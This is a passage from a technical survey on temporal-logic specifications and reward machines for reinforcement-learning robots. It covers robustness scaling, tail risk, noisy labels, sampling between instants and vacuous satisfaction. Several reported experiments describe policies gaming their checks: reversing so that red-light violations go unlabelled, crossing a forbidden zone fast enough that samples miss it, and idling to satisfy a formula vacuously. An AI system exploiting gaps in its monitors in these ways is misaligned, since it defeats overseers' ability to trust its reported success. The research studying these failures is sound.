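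*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that a score built from different physical units has no direct physical meaning, a limitation that comes from the standard definition of robustness. The problem is common in driving, where a formula may combine a speed of 60 mph with an angle of 1.6 degrees, as *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) points out.

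The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the predicate's range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls this "essential in practice". Its example is a robot that must keep its position above 5, on a scale of 0 to 10, and its battery above 30%. At position 6, the unscaled robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%.

The range must be chosen carefully, because one that is too wide can bring scores misleadingly close to zero. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a formula about speed and engine revolutions. Dividing by a common range of 2,100 turns a speed margin of 45 into 0.02, which looks like a near violation even though the speed is far from its limit. Using a separate range for each quantity doesn't always prevent this. In *Model Predictive Robustness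 of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), the constant for "in the same lane" had to cover vehicles that were unusually far apart, so ordinary traffic scored close to zero.

Scaling makes the margins comparable, but the last row of the table still favours the policy that fails one run in five.

### Tail risk, caps and constraints

A policy can also be judged by its worst runs. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, apply risk measures from finance to robustness. Their main measure is value-at-risk, computed on negated robustness. With the sign reversed, its value at the 95% level is the robustness that a policy reaches or exceeds in 95% of runs. Conditional value-at-risk, with the same sign change, is the average robustness of the worst 5% of runs. In the first example, both measures are 0.1 for the cautious policy and −0.5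 for the bold one, so the cautious policy ranks higher on both. If the sign-reversed value-at-risk at the 95% level is positive, the policy satisfies the formula in at least 95% of runs.

The result depends on the level chosen. At the 75% level, value-at-risk gives the bold policy a margin of 1 because it ignores the size of any losses in the worst quarter of runs. Conditional value-at-risk includes those losses and gives a margin of −0.2.

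Lindemann and colleagues tested six fixed routes for a hospital robot that had to visit A and then B while avoiding two areas where people might be. The exact positions of these areas were random. The table shows lower bounds on the robustness of each route at three levels, from 6,500 simulated runs.

| Route | 90% of runs | 95% of runs | 97.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.34 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
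| 2 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Routes 4 to 6 look equally good in every column except the last, where only route 6 keeps its margin. Such bounds need many runs. To hold with 99.9% confidence, the 97.5% bound uses roughly the sixth-worst of the 6,500 runs. With fewer than about 6,100 runs, the method gives no finite bound.

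This method can also rank trained networks. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used it to pick the least risky of four neural networks that kept a simulated car in its lane. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds conditions under which a network's risk stays acceptable when the system differs from the one that produced the data. Training a network to reduce tail risk is harder than ranking networks by it, because at the 95% level only one run in 20 contributes to the conditional value-at-risk.

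*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) uses risk signal temporal logic, which applies the risk measure to each predicate instead of the whole formula. This makes planning easier but gives a weaker guarantee. If a robot has a 99% chance of being outside D at each of 600 instants, and the errors are independent, its chance of staying out throughout is about 0.2%. Errors at neighbouring instants are usually correlated, so the real chance would be higher, but the limits on single predicates don't determine how much higher.

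A cap on the margin is simpler and works during training. If no run can score more than 0.1, the cautious policy keeps its average of 0.1 and the bold one drops to 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.02. The cap also lowers U* to 0.1, so Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's bound guarantees that the cautious policy always succeeds. In this example, any cap below 0.25 favours the cautious policy. But a cap removes the incentive to build a margin above it, so it should be at least as large as the disturbances the designer expects.

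Smooth caps also depend on scale. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) passes each predicate through tanh, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1. With margins in metres, the bold policy still scores higher after tanh, by 0.52 to 0.10, but with the same margins in decimetres, the cautious policy scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.60.

The soft labels of Bozkurt and colleagues have a similar effect. In their worked example, the probability that a predicate holds rises from 0 at half a unit outside the boundary to 1 at half a unit inside, and further margin doesn't increase it. With distances in metres, the cautious policy would score 0.6 for a single visit to B and the bold one 0.8. If the probability reached 1 at 10 centimetres inside the boundary, the cautious policy would score 1. The scores therefore depend on the width of the band over which the probability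 rises, and choosing that width amounts to a guess about real disturbances.

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum satisfaction probability and maximise robustness among the policies that meet it. Bartocci and colleagues do this with a penalty proportional to any shortfall in probability. If the delivery robot must succeed 95% of the time, the bold policy falls short by 0.15 but has an expected robustness 0.6 higher, so the penalty must be more than 4 per unit of shortfall to reverse the ranking. For their chemical model, they required a probability of at least 0.75 and tuned one reaction rate. Over ten repetitions, the search reached an average satisfaction probability of 1, using about 3,440 simulated runs per repetition.

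A neural policy has far more parameters to tune, and the training program must estimate the satisfaction probability repeatedly as the policy changes. With 100 runs per estimate, as in that experiment, the standard error is about two percentage points when the true probability is 95%, so the estimates can't reliably distinguish a policy that just meets the requirement from one that just misses it.

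## What happens when the labels are wrong?

Every guarantee about a formula applies to the trace that the labelling function produces. In most of the experiments so far, that function was a few lines of code that read exact positions from a simulator. On a real robot, it may be a camera classifier or a threshold on a noisy sensor. The recorded trace can then differ from the true one, and the automaton follows only the recorded trace.

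Suppose the delivery robot is on open floor and its classifier wrongly reports "in A" once. The automaton moves from q₀ to q₁, and no transition leads back. The policy has q₁ as an input, so it drives to B without a parcel. The automaton then accepts a run that violates the formula, even if every other label is correct. A missed label usually does less harm, because a robot that spends ten steps in A needs only one correct reading. Even if the classifier falsely reports A on only 0.1% of steps, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false report, assuming the errors are independent.

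A label set by a distance threshold is wrong mainly when the robot is near the edge of a zone. Suppose the robot stops one centimetre outside A, and its position sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of one centimetre. Each reading has a 16% chance of placing the robot inside A, so ten independent readings have about an 82% chance of producing at least one false "in A" label. One such label is enough for the automaton to record that the robot has the parcel, even though the robot never entered A. In the STL version of the task, the same error makes the measured μ_A vary by a centimetre or two around −0.01, which barely matters.

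If the designer knows the error never exceeds five centimetres, a margin solves this problem. The program reports A only when the measured μ_A is at least 0.05, and reports D whenever the measured μ_D is at least −0.05. Every reported visit to A is then real, and the program reports D for every measured position that is actually inside it. But this method needs a distance and a bound on its error, and a classifier that mistakes one object for another provides neither.

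### Digging twice in the same square

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies wrong labels using a small mining task. A robot on a grid must dig up gold, which lies in the four rightmost squares, and take it to a depot. Delivering the gold earns a reward of 1, each move carries a penalty of 0.05, and digging has no penalty. The episode ends when the robot reaches the depot, with or without gold. The robot knows its position but can't tell whether a dig produced gold. It has only an estimate, for each square, of the probability that gold is there. In one version, the errors in these estimates were similar across the squares, while in the other, the estimates wrongly gave a single worthless square a high probability of gold.

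The researchers compared three ways of using the estimates to track the state of the reward machine:

- Thresholding treats a label as true if its probability is at least 0.5, and then updates the machine as if there were no doubt.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- "Belief Updating+" keeps the same probabilities but counts each square only once.

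All three methods were close to optimal when the estimates were perfect. Thresholding worked despite small errors but failed as soon as the estimate for one square fell on the wrong side of 0.5. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the policy kept digging in the same square. Belief Updating+ performed much better with imperfect estimates.

The repeated digging follows from the update rule. If b is the current belief that the robot has gold, and p is the estimate for the square, one dig changes the belief to

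b′ = b + (1 − b)p

In a follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) work through a square with an estimated probability of 0.3 of containing gold. Under the independent rule, which treats each dig as separate evidence, the belief that the robot has found gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which is 0.97 after ten. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so every dig there has the same result and the correct belief stays at 0.3. Digging in a different square with the same estimate would raise the correct belief to 0.51 if the two squares are independent, but the robot would have to move there. Under the independent rule, a second dig in either square raises the belief equally, and digging in the same square avoids the move.

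Belief Updating+ works because the program can list the squares where the robot has already dug. It can't make such a list from camera images, because two views of one place are never identical and their errors may be linked in unknown ways. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network to predict the machine's state directly from the history of observations and actions. The training data include the true machine state at each step, and a second dig in the same square never changes the outcome, so the network can learn to ignore it.

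A learned belief can also decrease. Suppose a classifier is 50% sure that the delivery robot is in A, and a moment later a landmark shows that it was in the corridor all along. The belief in q₁ should return to zero, but the independent rule can't move that probability back because the automaton has no transition from q₁ to q₀. Li and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that in some partially observable environments, the independent rule is incorrect no matter how good the label probabilities are.

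### The same errors in neural policies

The 2024 study also trained neural policies. In Traffic Light, a car must drive through a junction to collect a package and then return home. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses, and the penalty for running a red light arrives only when it gets home. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure that three chores are done. Each has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which until it enters the kitchen. These are the behaviours that the researchers observed:

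| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Learned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in one worthless square rated 60% likely to hold gold, then leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same squares | Digs in several squares |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Stays outside | Goes in and does the chores |

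The light is red less than half the time, so thresholding always concludes that a reversing car has not run a red light. The policy ends up preferring to reverse, the one manoeuvre that hides its violations from the labels. In Kitchen, the independent rule gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of being done after t steps outside, or 98% after ten steps, so the robot has no reason to go in. Thresholding succeeded there by luck, because it assumes that no chore is done, which is often false but sends the robot inside, where it can check.

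The learned belief did about as well as a policy with access to the true labels, while a recurrent policy that did not use the reward machine made almost no progress. Training the belief used 2,000 episodes per task with correct labels and machine states. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may appear too rarely in such data. For example, a delivery robot that moves at random may seldom complete a delivery.

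In a third task, a simulated car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The labels were least certain near the distance at which a touch begins to count, just as they are at the edge of a zone. All three methods still produced good policies, because the car could drive closer until the label was clear. The reward during training came from the true labels, so stopping near that distance lowered the expected reward.

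Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, studied label errors that begin only after training. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds with perfect labels and hand-written reward machines, then altered a given share of the labels by removing or replacing one observation. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, a sign at the start shows which symbol to fetch and sometimes which room to fetch it from.

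| Labels altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

Failures in SymbolWorld are more worrying than those in CookieWorld, even though SymbolWorld looks robust. A failed agent in CookieWorld wandered until the 500-step time limit, while one in SymbolWorld always went to a wrong symbol. At 30% noise, failed runs in SymbolWorld took 20.6 steps, against 20.5 for successful ones. If noise changes the sign the first time the agent reads it, the machine moves to the state for a different errand, and the agent carries out that errand even if every later label is correct. Random noise seldom hits that reading, but Nodari and Cerutti point out that carefully timed noise could.

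### Learning the machine from noisy labels

These studies all assume that somebody has written the reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the machine and the policy together from noisy labels. For each run, the program draws ten possible traces, including each label with a probability equal to its estimated probability of being true. A logic-based learner then searches for a small machine that accepts the traces of successful runs and rejects those of failed ones. The learner can ignore an unlikely trace for a penalty. The program learns a new machine when the current one disagrees too much with how runs ended, so whether each run succeeded must be known for certain.

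Parac and colleagues describe noise levels by the sensor's confidence, the probability that something is there when the sensor reports it. This can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy. In one of their examples, two of the 108 squares on a map have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every square. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%, because it can give false alarms in the other 106 squares. They tested confidence values of 100%, 90% and 80%. On that map, a confidence of 80% corresponds to a sensor that errs on about one reading in 200. In the main experiments, the noise affected only the sensors for the first stage of each task.

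The experiments compared Prob-IRM with three baselines: ISA, which learns a machine but assumes the labels are true; a hand-written machine with the same noisy labels; and a recurrent PPO policy. Across three errands in a grid-world office and three tasks in WaterWorld, Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as the hand-written machine, except on the longest errand at 80% confidence, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. ISA solved five of the six tasks without noise but did much worse with noise. The recurrent policy failed all the office tasks and one WaterWorld task.

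When every agent's sensors were 80% accurate, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to drop at four and collapsed at five. With five locations, a sampled trace keeps all the necessary labels with probability 0.8⁵, or about one third, so most of the successful examples are missing at least one step.

Prob-IRM also uses the independent update. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the robot stands still while the belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96% over three readings. The reward also depends on this belief, so a policy could in principle earn reward by waiting at a doubtful final location. Parac and colleagues report little practical effect in their experiments, but one of their tests gives some reason for caution. When they replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, neither Prob-IRM nor the hand-written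 machine reached the best possible performance. A fixed classifier gives the same wrong answer on every visit to the same square, which is what the mining robot exploited. The test also made the sensors noisier in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

Prob-IRM still needs a list of propositions and a sensor for each. Inferring a machine from raw state trajectories is harder, because the learner must discover the zones as well as their order. Suppose the learner is given only the robot's positions and whether each run succeeded. If every successful run passed through A and a nearby doorway, "A, then B" and "doorway, then B" fit the data equally well. Labels only partly resolve this. If B can be reached only through A, Prob-IRM would learn "reach B" instead of "A, then B", as Parac and colleagues acknowledge. That machine would be wrong in a building where the robot could reach B without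 passing through A.

According to Parac and colleagues, a method by Verginis and others improves its estimate of the labelling function while it learns the machine. The method has to recognise repeated visits to the same state, which is difficult when positions are continuous. The recurrent network of Li and colleagues maps raw observations directly to a machine state, but someone must first supply the machine and the correct states for training.

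### Labels from a vision-language model

A pretrained model that recognises drawers and windows could supply the labels without a new classifier for each task. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, both to write reward machines from English and to label images. The model answers simple questions about single images, such as whether a drawer is open, and the reward machine keeps track of the order of events.

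Their belief update improves on the independent one by accounting for how often each label is wrong and which labels can occur together. In one grid world, for example, every object has both a colour and a shape. The belief that the robot has reached a red object rises to only 6% if the model outputs "red" but no shape, but to 84% if it outputs "red" and "circle".

The most informative results come from a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. The table shows success rates over five training runs. All the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

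| Task | Labels taken as true | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The model labelled the locks and the cube correctly in at least 97% of images, but "the window is fully open" in only 59%. Since the window was open in 36% of the images, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 64% of the time. The arm could still learn to open the window, probably because the window must be unlocked first and RM-VLM's reward machine has extra states for the locks, whose labels are reliable. The two simpler methods used machines without those states, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better update.

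True labels would have helped much only on the closing and locking task. Even there, a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same noisy labels, so some policies can evidently learn well despite label errors that impair others. That algorithm did worse on the two cube tasks, however.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also flipped labels at random in the grid world, on a task with six objects to visit under rules about their order. When each label had a 2% chance of being flipped and the program took the labels as true, the machine entered a wrong state in 46% of episodes. The success rate was 55%, compared with 79% using RM-VLM's belief and 0% using independent updating. With a 5% chance of flipping, the success rate using RM-VLM's belief was still 52%, but it fell to zero when the researchers told the program that the error rate was twice its true value. Telling the program half the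 true value did no harm.

### Replacing the hand-built bridge

The argument for learned labels is that they remove the need to hand-build a mapping from the robot's observations to the formula's propositions. RM-VLM supports much of this argument. Its labelling needed no access to the simulator's internal state and used a single set of images for several tasks. In the two domains where the labels were accurate, its policies did about as well as policies trained with true labels.

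Critics can reply that the bridge is still there, but is now a classifier that nobody has verified. Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the error rates from trajectories with correct labels, so some of the manual work remains. They also trained their policies with propositions, reward machines and label probabilities written by experts. The language model reproduced the expert machines in 114 of 120 attempts when it also had to invent the propositions, but no policy was trained on its output. (Whether the machine captures what the user wanted is a separate problem.)

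The reply is the stronger argument where guarantees are concerned. If every label in a run is correct, the recorded trace is the true one, and therefore

P(formula true) ≥ P(recorded trace satisfies it) − P(at least one wrong label)

If 99% of recorded traces satisfy the formula and 5% of runs contain a wrong label, the robot actually satisfies the formula in at least 94% of runs. The bound is pessimistic because many wrong labels don't change whether a trace satisfies the formula. To use it, an engineer would have to measure the fraction of runs that contain a wrong label. Accuracy per image is not enough, because with 600 images per run and independent errors, a classifier that is 99.9% accurate gets every image right in only 55% of runs.

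The engineer must also measure the errors on runs of the trained policy. In the mining task, a classifier that was wrong about only one square of the grid would score well on randomly chosen squares, but a policy that had learned to dig there would encounter the error in every episode. If the engineer checked 300 runs of the final policy and found no wrong labels, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its runs contain one. At 600 images per run, this would mean checking 180,000 images, and repeating the check whenever further training changed the policy.

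## Does a formula checked at sampled instants hold between them?

Even a trace whose labels are all correct covers only the instants the program sampled. A learned policy picks an action, and a monitor reads a label, perhaps two or ten times a second. The robot keeps moving between samples, and the STL version of the delivery task applies to those moments too.

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and the program samples its position every 0.5 seconds, so it moves one metre per step. Zone D is now a strip 0.6 metres wide that lies across its path. If the robot is 0.2 metres in front of the strip at one sample, it is 0.2 metres beyond the strip at the next. The robot spent 0.3 seconds in D, yet every label in the trace is correct and none contains D. If the timing of the samples is random, a sample lands in the strip on 60% of crossings, and the other 40% do not appear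 in the trace.

Training can make this worse. Below 1.2 metres per second, at least one sample must land in the strip, but above that speed some crossings go unrecorded. If the reward subtracts a point for each recorded step in D, a policy loses fewer points on average by crossing faster. A policy that always starts from the same place could learn a speed at which it never loses a point.

### The time step changes the meaning

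The operator X refers to the next sample, which is half a second away at two samples per second and a tenth of a second away at ten. "Stay in A for ten steps" likewise shrinks from five seconds to one. Continuous time has no next instant, so X has no counterpart in STL. Formulas that use only F, G and U, without time limits, are less sensitive to the sampling rate. Their truth value stays the same if faster sampling only repeats each label, but it can change if the extra samples include a new label such as {D}.

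A time limit in seconds may not be a whole number of sampling steps. Furia and Rossi (2018), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, give the example of a limit of 2 time units sampled every 0.3 units, which is 6⅔ steps. They round down to 6 for "always" and up to 7 for "eventually", so that rounding never makes the requirement stricter.

The discount factor also applies per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value in 69 steps, which is about 35 seconds at two steps per second but only 7 seconds at ten. An engineer who switches from two steps per second to ten must raise γ to about 0.998 to keep the same discounting per second.

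### A margin for "always"

A limit on the robot's speed gives a simple repair. Let h be the robot's distance from the strip, counted as negative inside it. At a top speed of 2 metres per second, h changes by at most L = 2 metres per second. With samples spaced Δ = 0.5 seconds apart, every moment is within Δ/2 of some sample, so h at that moment differs from its value at that sample by at most

LΔ/2 = 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5 metres

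If h is at least 0.5 at every sample, it can't fall below zero in between. The robot in the example has a clearance of only 0.2 metres, so it fails this test.

Two neighbouring samples together give a sharper bound. If h is a at one sample and b at the next, its lowest possible value between them is (a + b − LΔ)/2. For clearances of 0.2 and 0.2, this is −0.3, which is exactly how deep the robot was at the middle of the strip. For clearances of 0.8 and 0.3, it is 0.05, so that step is safe even though one clearance was less than half a metre.

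*Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) develops this idea for a timed logic closely related to STL. If the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and the sampled signal satisfies the formula with enough robustness, the continuous signal satisfies it as well. The simplest such condition is a speed limit. The limit comes from the robot's motors, not its network, so the argument works for any learned policy, but only for runs that have been recorded.

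The margin can cause the test to reject safe runs. A robot that drives down the middle of a doorway 0.9 metres wide has at most 0.45 metres of clearance, so it fails the half-metre test even though the run is safe. With ten samples per second, the margin shrinks to 0.1 metres and the run passes. L depends on the predicate. For a rule about speed, the relevant limit is the robot's maximum acceleration.

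### "Eventually" and "until"

For "eventually", sampling errs in the opposite direction. If a sample places the robot in A, it was there, so the formula needs no margin. But the robot may cross A between two samples, and the trace then fails the formula even though the run satisfied it. A margin would make the check even stricter. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in planning. A planner that checks "always" only at grid points may produce an unsafe route, while one that requires "eventually" to hold at a grid point may needlessly reject a better route.

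"Until" combines both problems. The formula ¬D U B requires the robot to stay out of D until it reaches B. Every sample before the arrival should clear D by half a metre, but the last of them guarantees that the robot stays out of D for only the next quarter of a second, so the robot could still enter D in the quarter-second before the first sample in B. The engineer can close this gap by requiring either the first sample in B to clear D by half a metre as well, or the sample before it to clear D by the full LΔ, one metre.

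Sampling can also hide a missed time limit. Suppose a patrol robot must always be within 10 seconds of its next visit to A, and its position is sampled every 0.5 seconds. It leaves A just after the sample at 0 seconds and returns just before the sample at 10.5 seconds. The sample at 0 seconds passes because the robot is still in A, and the sample at 0.5 seconds passes because the robot is back in A at the sample exactly 10 seconds later. But at 0.25 seconds the robot is more than 10 seconds from its return, which violates the limit.

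### Which formulas survive sampling

Furia and Rossi worked out how far such changes can go. They use metric temporal logic (MTL), which has time intervals like STL but yes-or-no propositions instead of predicates, so they can't use a speed limit. Instead, they assume that each new label lasts for at least one sampling period, and they call such behaviour "non-Berkeley".

Their main theorem covers "flat" formulas, in which no temporal operator contains another. The formula must hold at every moment, so it has an implicit "always" in front, and the patrol rule counts as flat. If a flat formula is true in continuous time, it is also true of the samples after conversion to steps and rounding. In the other direction, the intervals have to change by one sampling period at each end. With a sample every 0.5 seconds, this gives:

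| True at every sample | Therefore true at every moment |
|---|---|
| In A at some point 5 to 10 seconds from now | In A at some point 4.5 to 10.5 seconds from now |
| In A throughout the period 5 to 10 seconds from now | In A throughout the period 5.5 to 9.5 seconds from now |

For "until", they either make further adjustments or switch to a version, similar to the repair above, that requires both parts to hold at the final moment. They also prove that no adjustment can use tighter intervals without changing the rest of the formula's structure.

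The timed delivery task puts one deadline inside another, so it isn't flat. Furia and Rossi show how such formulas can hold in continuous time but fail on the samples. Suppose a robot must at some point spend a continuous half second in A. A robot that is in A from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds does this, but only the sample at 0.5 seconds falls in that interval, and the sampled formula requires two in a row. Untimed operators can be nested without this problem, but Furia and Rossi prove this only from continuous time to samples. An engineer can therefore conclude from a failing trace that the run failed, but not from a passing trace that it succeeded.

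The slow-change assumption is the main obstacle for learned policies. The robot that crossed the strip in 0.3 seconds violates it at two samples per second. Sampling every 0.3 seconds would catch that crossing, but a robot that cuts across the edge of a round zone can be inside for an arbitrarily short time. No sampling period is short enough to guarantee catching every such entry unless something else constrains the policy's path.

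Furia and Rossi turn their theorem into a verification method that returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". In one example, a proposition stays true forever once it becomes true, yet the method can't confirm that it is still true one time unit later, whatever the sampling period. Rewriting the formulas in an equivalent form solves this case. The method also needs the whole system written as MTL formulas, and an engineer doesn't have those for a trained network.

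### Synchronous STL

Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide time into ticks of equal length and assume that no signal changes its value during a tick, an assumption they call the Signal Invariance Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an STL formula is true in continuous time exactly when its synchronous version is true at the ticks. They can then translate the formula into a form of LTL and check it with SPIN, an existing verification program. The assumption makes the problem decidable, whereas verifying STL in continuous time is undecidable in general.

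Their main example is a model of the heart's electrical system with 33 nodes. One rule requires a beat of the lower chambers 180 to 240 milliseconds after each beat of the upper ones. The model produces 1,000 values per second, so the limits become 180 and 240 ticks, and the hypothesis holds by construction. The example therefore can't show what happens when a signal changes between ticks, and it involves no learned controller.

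A moving robot violates the hypothesis because its position changes during every tick. Roop and colleagues suggest choosing a sampling rate that meets the Nyquist criterion, at least twice the signal's highest frequency, and argue that the samples then miss no relevant change. This rate allows an engineer to reconstruct the signal, but the samples themselves can still miss its peaks. For example, if a sine wave swings between −1 and 1 once per second, four samples per second can all fall at about 0.71 or −0.71. The formula "always below 0.8" is then true at every sample, although the wave reaches 1 every second. Furia and Rossi add that the sampling theorem doesn't strictly apply to yes-or-no labels, because their sudden jumps contain arbitrarily high frequencies.

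### Planning for every moment

Other researchers keep continuous time and calculate what happens between samples. Yang, Belta and Tron (2020), in *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL*, plan for linear systems whose action stays constant between updates. They use the exact formula for the motion between updates to derive lower bounds on each predicate, with separate bounds for "always" and "eventually". The planner can space its updates unevenly. Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, gives a theoretical result for nonlinear systems, but it is about synthesizing a controller, not verifying a trained one.

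Uzun and Açıkmeşe add variables to the equations of motion that accumulate information about the formula. A simplified version for "always" starts a variable z at zero and increases it at a rate equal to the square of the current violation. When the robot crosses the strip, its depth in D rises from zero to 0.3 metres and back in 0.3 seconds, so z ends at 0.009. The planner requires z to end at zero, which rules out the crossing wherever the grid points lie. Earlier planners did this for "always". Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend it to "eventually" and "until" with a continuous counterpart of a product. They use a product because it is zero whenever any of its factors is zero.

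This method needs a known model of the dynamics, depends on a smoothing parameter, and is only as accurate as its numerical integration. A program that evaluated the violation only at the two original samples would add nothing to z and miss the crossing again. Uzun and Açıkmeşe tested the method on a simple point-mass model and a simulated quadrotor, planning individual trajectories instead of training a policy. Training a policy through a differentiable simulator could in principle use the same extra variables, but they didn't test this.

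### Are fast control loops enough?

Many practitioners would reply that real controllers run fast enough to make the gap negligible. Roop and colleagues give a version of this argument, noting that physical objects have inertia and that designers of embedded software commonly assume the controller reacts infinitely fast compared with the machine it controls. At 2 metres per second, the margin LΔ/2 is 10 centimetres with ten samples per second and one millimetre with 1,000.

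The reply is correct about the size of the margin, but the margin still has to be included. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that violations may still occur between BarrierNet's updates, which happen ten times a second, and they leave the problem to future work. They also attribute the failure of their untrained barriers to this effect. That explanation is plausible but untested, because they don't report a run with a shorter time step.

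Whether ten updates per second is fast enough also depends on the controller. Under the barrier rule, a robot at distance b from D may approach at a speed of up to pb. At 10 centimetres from D, with p = 1 per second, the robot moves at most one centimetre before the next update. With p = 20, it may drive at 2 metres per second and end up 10 centimetres inside D, even though it obeyed the rule at the update. Liu and colleagues propose raising p when no action satisfies the barrier condition, but this can also let the robot travel further into D between updates.

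Speeding up the whole loop makes learning harder, because the same task takes more steps. Under the PAC guarantee for finitary formulas, five times as many steps require at least 125 times as many samples. But the policy can act less often than the program checks the formula. A simulator can record the robot's position 1,000 times a second while the policy acts twice a second, and the labelling function can report D if any of the 500 positions since the last action was in D. The margin then falls to a millimetre without adding any steps for the policy.

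This is harder when the labels come from a camera. At 30 frames per second, the margin would be about 3 centimetres, but a classifier that outputs only yes or no gives no distance to compare with it. The engineer instead needs an assumption like Furia and Rossi's about how long each label lasts.

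## Does the formula say what its author meant?

Even with perfect labels and fast sampling, a robot can satisfy a formula without doing what its author wanted. Advocates of formal specifications often contrast them with reward functions that a policy can exploit. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) warns that even hand-crafted rewards are open to "reward hacking", in which an agent collects reward without achieving the real goal, and describes reward machines as more structured and easier to verify. Critics reply that a formula only makes the objective exact, and that a policy trained to satisfy it can still exploit any loophole in the formula.

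The rule "whenever the robot picks up a parcel, it eventually delivers it" can be written G(pick → F deliver). A robot that never picks up a parcel satisfies this formula with probability 1, while a working robot that drops its parcel in 2% of runs satisfies it with probability 0.98. A learner that perfectly maximized this probability would therefore produce the idle robot.

Rewarding robustness can make this worse. The STL rule could require the robot to reach B within 30 seconds whenever it is in A. At each moment, the robustness of "if p then q" is the larger of −ρ(p) and ρ(q). A robot that stays five metres from the centre of A has μ_A = −4, so its run scores 4. A robot that visits A and delivers to B scores at most 1, the value of μ_B at the centre of B.

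### Detecting empty success

Verification researchers call this problem vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying it in 2001 and giving an efficient way to detect it. Kupferman and Vardi later defined a formula as vacuous when it holds but some part of it does not affect the result. Vacuity checks are now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

To test whether "deliver" matters, the checker replaces it with "false", as if delivery were impossible. The formula becomes G(pick → F false), which is equivalent to G ¬pick. If every run of the system satisfies this stronger formula, the delivery requirement had no effect. Otherwise the checker finds a run in which the robot picks up a parcel and, because the original formula holds, later delivers. *LASA* (2025) calls such a run an "interesting witness" in its summary of the theory.

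The same idea works for single recorded runs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers a rule that any request in the first five seconds must be acknowledged within ten. A monitor can check separately whether a request occurred in those five seconds. If none did, the run satisfied the rule vacuously.

Adding F pick to the formula rules out the idle robot, but a robot that picks up ten parcels and then delivers one still satisfies it, because the single delivery comes after all ten pickups. A vacuity check doesn't detect this, since the run would violate the formula if delivery were impossible. The author could write G(pick → X(¬pick U deliver)), which requires a delivery before the next pickup, but only after noticing the problem.

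### Learned policies that avoid the condition

In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) looked for vacuity in trained policies. In a version of the grid world FrozenLake, the agent had to reach a goal, avoid holes, and obey G(act → F reset), where "act" marks an optional square. One eight-move route visits the "act" square and then the "reset" square, and another avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

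Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and measured the share of each policy's successful runs that satisfied the reset rule vacuously. With a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, this share was on average 0.24 higher than for learned policies with similar success and task reward. With potential-based shaping added, it was 0.17 lower. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the learner found different policies among equally good ones under the two rewards.

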